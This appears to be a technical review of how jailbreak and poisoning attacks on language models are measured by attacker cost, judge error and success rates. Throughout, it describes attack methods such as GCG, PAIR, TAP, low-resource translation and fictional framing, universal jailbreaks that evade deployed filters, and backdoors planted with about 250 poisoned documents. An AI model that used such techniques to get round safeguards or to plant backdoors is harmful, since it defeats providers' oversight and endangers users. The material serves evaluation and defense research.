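# Measuring attacker cost in queries, samples, compute and human effort for language model attacks

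## Why limits on changes to an input gave way to limits on the attacker's resources

Companies that offer language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Many also add separate filters that screen prompts and responses. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single attack method that works on most requests in a harm category, though each study sets its own threshold. Researchers test safeguards by attacking them. They increasingly report the queries, computation, expert hours or money needed for a successful attack, as well as how often attacks succeed. Earlier research on image classifiers instead limited how far an attacker could alter an image and tested whether the classifier still labeled it correctly. Such limits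 do not carry over to prompts, which is largely why evaluators began measuring the attacker's resources.

The standard score for an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a response that a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. Since models usually pick their words partly at random, an attack that fails once may succeed on a second try; p stands for the chance that one attempt on a given request succeeds. ASR@N is the attack success rate when the attacker may make up to N attempts on each request:

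ASR@N = (requests with at least one success in N attempts) ÷ (all requests tested)

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) stresses that ASR@100 is a fraction of requests, not of responses. A request that yields one harmful response in a hundred attempts still counts as a full success.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data and gave them to three models, for 150 cases. A keyword judge, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, counted 144 successes (96.0%). A language model that followed a published rubric for how specific and convincing an answer is classified only 4 as successes (2.7%). The researchers read the final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the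 request back into English. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of attack success rates often cannot support the conclusions people draw from them, because the rates measure different things or measure the intended thing badly.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. With white-box access, an attacker can see the model's internals and compute how a change to the input would shift the output. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and read the results. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that an evaluator may also cap the number of queries. Attackers can fix an attack in advance (a static attack) or design or revise it against the particular defense they face (an adaptive attack).

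### A limit on the change

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The one that dominated image research starts from an input x, say a photograph, whose correct label is y. The attacker may add a change d to it, provided that the size of the change, its norm, is at most ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of d is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A classifier f is robust at x if

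f(x + d) = y for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They changed the colour values in a photograph by at most 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a value of 120 could change only to 119 or 121. The picture looks the same to a person, but the label from the classifier GoogLeNet changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) records.

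Goodfellow and colleagues justified the bound by reasoning that a change smaller than the sensor's precision carries no information, so a classifier should not respond to it. An evaluator who accepts this can give every permitted version of the photograph the same label as the original without looking at any of them.

If a defense satisfied the condition for the panda photograph at this ε, no combination of one-step changes would give the photograph another label. A toy picture with ten colour values has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 permitted versions, and a real photograph has vastly more. The guarantee would hold whatever the attacker knew and however long they searched, because it concerns which inputs exist, not how an attacker could find them. It would not cover two-step changes, other photographs, or shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a person barely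 notices such a shift, but it is a large change in these norms for most images.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) provides such a guarantee for a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier has a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which means that for 49% of test images it gives the right label and no change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5 can alter that label. This radius is small, since changing a single colour value in one pixel by half its range is enough to reach it.

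More often, researchers have no proof and test by attacking. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole contest as one formula, in which θ stands for the model's parameters and the loss L measures its error:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + d, y) over all permitted d ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defense. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs. These figures are only upper bounds on true robustness, since a better search may find a d that earlier searches missed. This happened often, and Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defenses that later work had shown to be weaker than first reported. But the disputes could be settled clearly, because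 anyone could refute a claim of robustness by exhibiting a permitted d that changed the label.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to make an input indistinguishable from the original, and they found no compelling case. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The norm bound was useful mainly as a common scale for comparing methods and as a minimum requirement, which Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

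### What goes missing when the input is a prompt

A limit on changes to an input requires an original to measure them from. In the image setting, someone else supplies the photograph and the attacker alters it, but a person trying to jailbreak a chatbot writes the whole prompt, and nobody compares it with an original. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, note that an attack doesn't need to be stealthy when the user is the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues had already described the same situation in image spam, where the sender composes the picture from scratch and there is no starting point. An evaluator could count edits from a chosen reference, such as the harmful request in its plainest wording, but the count would reflect a restriction that no real attacker accepts, because the attacker gains nothing by staying close to the reference.

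The label y has no counterpart either. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, but a language model may have many acceptable responses to a harmful request, such as refusals in different words or an answer to only the harmless part. The evaluator therefore has to define which responses count as failures. Carlini and colleagues used a condition that depends only on the output and doesn't refer to an original input. An input X succeeds if isToxic(Gen(X)) is true, where Gen(X) is the model's response and isToxic checks it for words on a list.

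A word list is a crude proxy for harm, but Rando and colleagues observe that "harmful" has no formal definition that could replace it. Evaluations rely on judges instead, with the results that Nguyen and colleagues found. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) note in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that a perfect judge would be equivalent to solving the jailbreak problem, presumably because a provider could run it on every response before releasing it.

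Even if an evaluator picked a reference prompt and a way to count edits, a small distance between two prompts would not mean they should get the same treatment. The questions "How do people detect counterfeit banknotes?" and "How do people make counterfeit banknotes?" differ by one word, and a provider may well want to answer the first and refuse the second. A rule that nearby prompts must get the same treatment would force an error on one of them. The argument from sensor precision doesn't apply here, because a reader notices every word.

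Two prompts can also be far apart in wording and close in meaning. A harmful request translated into Zulu may share no words with the English version and still have the same aim. Rando and colleagues list role-play, social engineering, very long inputs and strings of near-gibberish among the forms of successful attacks. No value of ε works, because a limit tight enough to keep the meaning fixed would have to exclude many one-word changes, while a limit loose enough to admit the attacks people actually use would also admit a huge number of harmless prompts. Measuring distance in meaning instead of words would avoid this, but it requires a reliable test of whether a text keeps its harmful aim, which is the same problem the judge has to solve.

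Rando and colleagues trace the difference to the safety property. For images, the property depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the label should change, so the evaluator needs a limit that rules out such replacements. A jailbreak violates a property that does not depend on the input, because the model should never give the harmful response. The defender therefore has to defend against every possible prompt, except in the case of certificates that cover specified edits to a text.

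A claim that no successful prompt exists is very hard to support, because failed attacks are only weak evidence for it. Carlini and colleagues built test cases in which they knew an adversarial input existed, and the leading text attacks of 2023 failed to find it even though brute force could. An evaluator can instead record the resources attackers used before they succeeded or gave up.

### Robustness as a cost

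Cryptographers have long accepted that attacks always exist in principle, since anyone can try every key. They rely on the work factor, the effort an adversary needs to break a system. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) ties the term to an intruder with specified expertise and resources, so a work factor is incomplete without a description of the attacker. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *security strength* as S bits if breaking it should take roughly 2^S basic operations. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, that would take about 14 days for 80 bits and about ten trillion years for 128 bits. NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficient.

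Evaluators who measure a model's robustness by the resources an attack requires borrow this form of claim. They concede that some prompt will work, name a resource, and ask whether a realistic attacker would use as much of it as the attack would take. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the advantage with two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other only on the tenth, so ASR@10 is 100% for both even though the second takes ten times as many attempts. Shirey also considers the attacker's payoff, writing in the entry on vulnerabilities that a flaw may be tolerable if it is very difficult to exploit or if the attacker would gain little. Shirey warns in the same entry that somebody will probably attack a widely used system when the attacks are well understood and easy, and public chatbots fit this description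 fairly well.

A target call, or query, is one response generated by the attacked model. An attacker call is one response from a separate model that helps write the attack. FLOPs, or floating-point operations, measure computation independently of the hardware. A budget is the limit an evaluator sets on any of these resources. If the more resistant model had still been refusing when a test stopped at ten attempts, the evaluator would have learned only that success takes more than ten, a result statisticians call a censored observation.

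Expressing security as a limit on the attacker's resources, as cryptography does, gives less confidence for language models than for ciphers. A designer can double the work of trying every key by adding one bit to a cipher's key, but no known setting does the same for a language model. Estimates of a cipher's strength also rest on years of public attempts to find shortcuts through a fixed algorithm. The measured effort for a jailbreak reflects only the easiest attack that someone happened to try on one version of a model, and a better attack can lower it at any time. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can also reuse it on many requests, or publish it, without repeating the search.

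In work on images, Mądry and colleagues had already limited the attacker to methods that follow the gradient of the loss, while keeping the norm bound. They likened this limit on methods to the cryptographer's assumption that an adversary has only polynomial computation time. For prompts, only the limit on the attacker's means remains unless someone finds a replacement for the norm.

### Limiting how unusual the text may be

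Boreiko and colleagues proposed such a replacement. They noticed that many jailbreaks look nothing like ordinary writing, and that providers could easily filter these out. Their threat model therefore limits a prompt's perplexity, a measure of how unusual the text is, and they also report the computation the attacker used.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An N-gram model estimates the chance of each token from the N − 1 tokens before it, simply by counting. Boreiko and colleagues used pairs of tokens (N = 2) and counted them in a collection of about one trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and code:

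P(b after a) = (times b follows a) ÷ (times a occurs)

They added one to each count so that unseen pairs would not get a probability of zero. The test then slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of the seven inverse probabilities:

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

A prompt's perplexity must stay below 38,276, which the researchers chose so that 99.9% of windows of natural text would pass. Suppose six pairs in a window each have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion. The perplexity is about 7,200, so the window passes. If two of the seven pairs have a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity rises to about 51,800 and the window fails. A window can therefore pass with an isolated oddity, such as a rare name, but not with a run of them.

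This allows different kinds of attacks to be compared on one scale. Earlier papers had reported fluency, queries, running time or prompt length in different combinations. Those that measured fluency often used perplexity scores from a language model, which are not comparable across models. A table of counts gives a text the same score whichever model is under attack, and anyone can look up which pairs caused a rejection. Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks against ten open-weight models on 300 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They tested each attack in its original form without the limit, then in a version adapted to satisfy it.

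| Attack | How it searches | Mean ASR, no limit | Mean ASR, adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random changes to an added string | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Gradient-guided changes to an added string | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves text placed before the request | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Extends the request token by token | 10% | 10% |

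The ASR of the original, static versions of PRS and GCG fell to effectively zero once the filter was on. An evaluator who tested only these versions would have concluded that the filter gave almost complete protection against the strongest attack in the set. Adapting the attacks to the filter restored most of their lost success. A stricter threshold, which only 95% of natural text passes, held the adapted PRS to about 25% on Llama2-7b, but it also rejected far more ordinary writing.

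The filter also increased the computation the attack needed. In a smaller test on Llama2-7b with 50 requests, the ASR of PRS fell from 90% to 62%, and the median computation per attack rose by about 50%, from 3.42 × 10¹⁶ to 5.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. When Boreiko and colleagues used perplexity computed by the target model instead of the table of counts, the ASR stayed at 62% while the computation rose to 2.34 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. They think this extra computation gives a false sense of security, because the attack still works. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue instead that increasing the resources an attack requires could protect a system as effectively as making the attack fail.

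Much of this disagreement goes away once someone specifies a compute budget. On a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable figure for data-centre hardware, the attack that needs more compute takes 39 minutes and the other takes about nine. Half an hour of machine time will deter few serious attackers, so Boreiko and colleagues seem right about this case, though a millionfold difference in compute would change the conclusion.

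The larger weakness of the perplexity limit is that it does not measure meaning. It relies on counts of which tokens tend to follow which, and a harmful request in everyday English consists of common token pairs. The filter rejected only one of the 300 HarmBench requests in plain English. The model still has to refuse the others, so a fluent rewording that gets past the model usually satisfies the limit too. PAIR, which rewrites requests in natural language, was no less successful on average when it had to stay within the limit. The filter rejected 68.7% of the same requests in Finnish, 29.0% in German and none in Chinese, which suggests that the threshold's effect depends heavily on the language and on how the tokenizer splits it.

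Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that manual attacks still outperformed automated ones at finding worst-case inputs. A limit on unusual text hardly restricts a skilled person who writes ordinary sentences. Such an attacker is limited instead by time, money and access to the model.

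## Fixing the attacker, the goal and the test of success before counting

Knowing that an attack took 40 queries is of little use by itself. The attacker may have studied the defense for months or never seen the model before, and the queries may have produced one harmful answer or a method that works on hundreds of requests. Evaluators have to define the attacker and the goal before counting, because changing just one of them can change the result tenfold.

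### What the attacker starts with

Access is the most familiar of these choices. It covers whether the attacker is white-box or black-box, as well as smaller permissions, such as seeing token probabilities or writing the opening words of the model's response. Evaluators also have to decide how much the attacker knows about the defense and which published attacks the attacker has already collected.

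In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI measure how much prior experience matters. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into complete attacks. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to test them, chose another 500. The researchers counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one of five harm categories, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

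Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6.3%) met this threshold, compared with 385 of the expert's (77%). Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (1.8%) and 231 (46%). Someone choosing at random would need about 56 tries on average to find a combination that works on Gemini, while someone with the red-teamer's experience would need about two. A count of attempts leaves out the time it took to gain that experience.

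Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but all 1,500 combinations were static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against the live model because running them at this scale would have cost too much, though they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The result therefore covers only attackers who don't learn from the model's refusals.

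### Writing the attacker down

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, give a formal way to record these choices. They study a different attack, distillation, in which someone sends prompts to a strong model (the teacher) and trains a cheaper model (the student) on its responses. Some defenses alter the responses so that a student learns less from them. The attacker is a triple:

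(Q, D, P)

Q is the query budget, the number of calls to the target. D is the data budget, the number of different prompts the attacker has. P is the interface profile, which lists what the attacker can send besides the prompt, what the provider does to a response before returning it, and whether the provider returns anything besides text. Anything the attacker does on their own machines does not count toward either budget.

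The researchers applied this to antidistillation sampling, a defense that biases the teacher's choice of words toward ones expected to harm the student. Its developers had tested it with Q = D = 5,231, so the attacker sent each prompt once. The defense cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's own accuracy by 20% in that test. Libon and colleagues kept the same prompts but gave the attacker more freedom. Deleting repeated passages from the collected responses, which requires no target calls, already recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. With Q = 2D, or 10,462 calls, the attacker could ask again after a wrong answer. The student then did almost as well as without the defense at the three weakest of the five settings tested. An interface that lets users write the first word of the response added about five percentage points more. The defense could therefore appear to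 work well or hardly at all, depending on which test a reader saw.

One suggestion for choosing Q is to base it on how many calls honest users need. A teacher with degraded responses makes more mistakes, so its customers, like the attacker, have to ask again. If customers needed 1.5 calls on average to get a correct answer, the evaluator should allow the attacker at least 1.5 × 5,231, or about 7,850 calls, because a provider could not enforce a lower limit without cutting off its customers. Another suggestion is to compare the budget with the attacker's next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch.

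Leaving local computation out of the count makes sense for a provider, which can limit calls but can't control the attacker's hardware. It fits jailbreaks less well, because an attack that searches for days on a downloaded model and then needs one target call would get the same count as a prompt someone typed in a minute. Evaluators can still leave local computation out if they say so, and they should also say whether they count attacker calls, judge calls and hours of expert work.

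### Counting documents or shares of a dataset

The unit used to measure attacker cost can determine whether a threat appears to grow or shrink. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular string of characters. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Earlier studies measured the planted documents as a share of the training data, for example 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more data, so a fixed share means more documents, and the attack seems to become impractical as models grow.

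Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The backdoor was a simple one that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. It failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every size. These documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. Each model's standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives:

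600 million parameters: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the training data

13 billion parameters: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the training data

The share needed fell by a factor of about 22, while the count stayed the same. A defender who assumed that the attacker needs a 0.1% share would have expected an attack on the largest model to require about 155,000 such documents, roughly 600 times the number needed.

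The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the poison entered during fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The share still affected concealment, because the backdoor was no longer hidden once poisoned examples outnumbered harmless ones.

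However, a count is only meaningful for a stated goal. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model that operates a computer run a command of the attacker's choosing. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, their largest model did so on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. About 500,000 documents raised this to 10.5% for one kind of trigger and 92.7% for another. The result for 2,500 documents comes from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 scored even lower, so the exact percentage is mostly noise. But 250 documents is clearly the number needed for one simple behaviour. When success is measured also matters, because in a related experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

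### One answer or a whole category

The goal of a jailbreak may be an answer to one request or a method that works across a category of requests. A search that takes 1,000 calls to the target model and produces a method for 100 requests averages ten calls per request. If the attacker has to repeat the search for every request, the average is 1,000. Evaluators should also say whether they tested the method on the requests used to develop it, since it may do worse on new ones.

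The stopping rule is just as important. An attacker might stop at the first response that looks successful or use the whole budget and keep the best result. Nguyen and colleagues found that such choices can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scenario, succeeded on 32% with only one. When both could use up to five, DeepInception reached 66% and the rewording attack fell to 16%. The change also reduced the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole difference.

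Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates stand for comparable quantities, with matching definitions of success, kinds of request and permitted resources. The second, measurement validity, is that the rates measure those quantities accurately. Their example of incoherence is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for the older attack GCG. The new method generated 392 responses to each request and kept the best, whereas GCG generated a single final response. If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. The researchers liken this to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

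A fair baseline gives the plain request as many attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues tried each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times on Llama 2 7B, with its sampling set to be unusually random, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the attack's apparent strength could have come from repeated attempts.

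Poorly chosen requests can also undermine validity. In the same set of 160, ten requests were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. The researchers judged that complying with one of them would clearly break the rules, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Answers to the harmless requests raise the reported success rate even though they break no rule. To guard against this, Timm and colleagues had specialists review half of their 360 requests and sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the requests, and the other three models in that test each complied with at most one.

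### How a judge's errors add up

The earlier example of translated requests comes from a larger comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, who ran eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each. They used the keyword judge, the judge with a published rubric, and a classifier trained on human preferences between responses.

| Attack | Final or candidate responses per request | Keyword judge | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
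|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewording | up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 1, after 250 search steps | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN | 1, after 100 search steps | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Example dialogues | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
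| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

None of these judges is consistently the strictest. The classifier accepted most translation results and no DeepInception results, while the rubric judge did nearly the reverse. When judges disagree, evaluators need responses that people have labelled independently to tell which judge is mistaken.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how errors distort even a test with one attempt per request. Let s be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. On average,

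measured rate = t × s + f × (1 − s)

In their example, two systems both have s = 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each but makes different kinds of errors. The measured rate is 46% for the first system (t = 76%, f = 16%) and 60% for the second (t = 90%, f = 30%). The second system looks much less safe, although both fail equally often.

Repeated attempts give a judge more chances to count a failed attack as a success. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests 100 times each to Llama 2. At least one response passed the keyword judge for 100% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and the rubric judge for 50%. From an informal reading, one of the researchers put the figure at about 42%. Some responses that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request.

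The arithmetic is simple. The judge correctly rejects one harmless response with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent, it rejects all of N harmless responses with probability (1 − f)^N, so

chance of at least one false success = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The judge that Timm and colleagues used provides a realistic value for f. It combines three automated scores, all of which must pass a threshold. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses and re-examined every disagreement. The judge had wrongly accepted 8 of 354 failures (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 real successes (23.6%). With f = 2.3%, the chance of at least one false success is 21% after ten attempts, 50% after 30 and 90% after 100. A judge that seems very reliable on single responses would therefore give an ASR@100 of about 90% for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

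That 90% is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for f runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, which gives 67% to 99% after 100 attempts. The validation sample may also exaggerate f, because two-thirds of it came from a selection balanced between responses the judge had accepted and rejected, and accepted responses are usually rarer than that. The researchers drew the other third at random from two well-defended models, and the judge wrongly accepted 2 of those 200 responses. That is an f of 1%, which gives 63% after 100 attempts.

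The judge's errors are probably not independent either. If they cluster on a few requests, fewer requests will show a false success than if the errors were independent. For example, if the judge errs on every response to 2.3% of the requests and never on the rest, the false ASR stays at 2.3% however many attempts the attacker makes. But an attack that uses a judge's scores to guide its search may find exactly the responses that the judge mistakes for successes. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues recommend a separate judge for the final verdict, though they acknowledge that their own study used the same model in both roles for some attacks.

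Missed successes matter less when an attack is repeated. If an attack really succeeds three times on a request and the misses are independent, this judge overlooks all three with probability 0.236³, or 1.3%. Over a long series of attempts, the judge's errors therefore tend to overstate success, which makes the attack seem to need fewer attempts than it does. When real successes are rare, a missed one can instead make the attack seem to need more.

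Requiring success across a category removes most of the false positives. Timm and colleagues first tested each attack on 8 requests per category. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 different requests, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tested it on all 72. It needed 54 successes out of 72 to count as universal. An attack that never worked would average fewer than two false successes in 72 requests, and if errors are independent, its chance of reaching 54 is less than one in 10⁷⁰. This protection depends on making only one attempt per request. With 60 attempts per request, about 75% of the requests would show a false success, so an attack that never worked could pass as universal.

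The high threshold also rejects attacks that work. Given the judge's error rates, the formula for the measured rate implies that an attack must really succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. The judge missed a third of the real successes on biological requests. If those misses were independent, an attack that always worked would reach 75% (54 of 72) on those requests only about one time in twelve.

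This weakens one of the study's more reassuring results, that the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four newest models. The providers' filters are probably the main reason for that result, since they blocked at least 80% of plain biological requests before the model could answer. The threshold is also attainable, because ten of the expert's attacks passed it for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the judge could have missed some successful attacks, and Timm and colleagues say that their tests may have produced more jailbreaks than they counted.

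### Whether the answer is any use

Human labels also have limits, because the red-teamers who labelled the 600 responses had no specialist training in chemistry or biology. They checked that a response was specific, actionable and relevant, but they could not check that it was correct. An attacker who makes 100 target calls and receives wrong instructions has gained very little.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure correctness without judging dangerous material. They took harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and made models refuse them, for example by training them to do so. Then they jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

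jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

The tax counts only cases where the jailbreak got an answer, so an attack that rarely works can still have a low tax. Across eight attacks and five sets of questions, the tax varied widely, even among attacks with similar success rates. An attack that fills the prompt with example exchanges reduced accuracy only a little, whereas some that rewrite the request reduced it far more, by up to 92% in mathematics. A model that normally gets 90% of answers right would get about 7% right after a 92% reduction. The attacker would then need about 14 answers for each correct one, and some way to recognise it.

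More capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five models from Anthropic, where they work, using multiple-choice questions mostly about biology. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning. If calls per correct answer rise in proportion, the attacker needs about 49% more calls on the weaker model and 8% more on the stronger one. The choice of attacks could partly explain the contrast with the 2025 results, since experienced red-teamers supplied most of the 28 jailbreaks, while the earlier study used published methods. But the difference between Haiku and Opus appears within a single study, where almost every jailbreak did no more damage to the stronger models than to the weaker ones.

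Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, which is appropriate for estimating what a determined attacker could get. Multiple-choice questions may make the loss look smaller than it would be in practice, because guesses are sometimes right. The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average. The loss may therefore still protect against some long and difficult projects.

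The researchers advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less accurate when they argue that the model is safe to release. That seems right, because attackers can choose the jailbreak that reduces accuracy the least. The strongest automated attack in the study evaded Anthropic's deployed filters on at least 92% of a small set of harmful biology prompts and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%.

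## Counting queries to the attacked model

Once an evaluator has fixed the attacker, the goal and the judge, target calls are the simplest resource to count. Every black-box attack has to make them, an evaluator can count them without knowing the model's size or hardware, and a provider can limit them. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, give these reasons for making target calls the main budget, and they count attacker calls separately. Under their rules, refusals, blocked responses and warm-up attempts all count as target calls, and ten responses returned in one batch count as ten.

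### How attacks use calls

The simplest attacks insert each request into fixed templates. With K templates, an attacker makes at most K target calls per request and no attacker calls. If the target always gives the same response to the same prompt, repeating those calls won't change the result. Repeated sampling, also called best-of-N, makes small random changes to the prompt and tries again until a response succeeds or the budget runs out. It also needs no attacker calls, and its success rate usually keeps rising with more attempts, though more and more slowly.

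Iterative attacks use a second language model to write the prompts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such attack, PAIR, in which the attacker model writes a prompt, the target responds and a judge scores the response. If the prompt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, response and score and writes a new prompt. Each round takes one attacker call, one target call and one judge call. The researchers ran 30 conversations per request, with at most three rounds in each, so each request used at most 90 target calls.

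*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP. The attacker model writes four variations of each current prompt, and an evaluator model discards any that drift from the original request before they reach the target. The ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round, for up to ten rounds. This allows 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 target calls per request, but the average was often below 30. On GPT-4 Turbo, discarding prompts early reduced the average from 55.4 target calls to 22.5. The attacker still has to generate and check the discarded prompts, so part of this reduction comes from replacing target calls with calls to other models.

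### The claim of twenty queries

Chao and colleagues reported that PAIR often needs fewer than twenty queries to produce a jailbreak. That was strikingly few in 2023, when GCG, the best-known automated attack, used about 256,000 per request. Comparing these counts somewhat overstates PAIR's advantage, because GCG needs white-box access, and an attacker who has a copy of the model can run those queries where no provider would see them.

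The PAIR figure also leaves out failed searches. In their 2024 revision, Chao and colleagues give the average number of queries per successful search on each model. Of the six models on which PAIR succeeded at all, only two had an average below 20. One was Claude Instant 1.2, at 13.7, which makes it look like an easier target than GPT-4, at 23.7. But PAIR succeeded on only 3 of 100 requests to Claude Instant, compared with 48 on GPT-4. If every failed search used all 90 calls, the totals were:

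Claude Instant: 3 × 13.7 + 97 × 90 ≈ 8,771 calls, or about 2,900 per success

GPT-4: 48 × 23.7 + 52 × 90 ≈ 5,818 calls, or about 121 per success

Twenty queries therefore fairly described a typical successful search on a weakly defended model, but not the effort an attacker should expect to need.

### Comparing attacks at equal budgets

ASR@B is ASR@N with attempts counted in target calls. Plotting it for every budget from 1 to B gives a success-budget curve. He and colleagues also report the average number of target calls per request. The attack stops at the first success, and a request that never succeeds counts as B calls.

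Suppose an attacker tries four requests with a budget of 20 calls each. Three succeed, on calls 1, 3 and 10, and the fourth never does. ASR@5 is 50%, ASR@20 is 75%, and the average is (1 + 3 + 10 + 20) ÷ 4 = 8.5 calls. The same average can be read off the curve, because the attacker makes call number b only on requests that are still unsolved after b − 1 calls:

average target calls = the sum, for b from 1 to B, of [1 − ASR@(b − 1)]

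Here ASR@0 is zero. An attack whose curve rises early has a low average even if its final success rate is no higher than another attack's.

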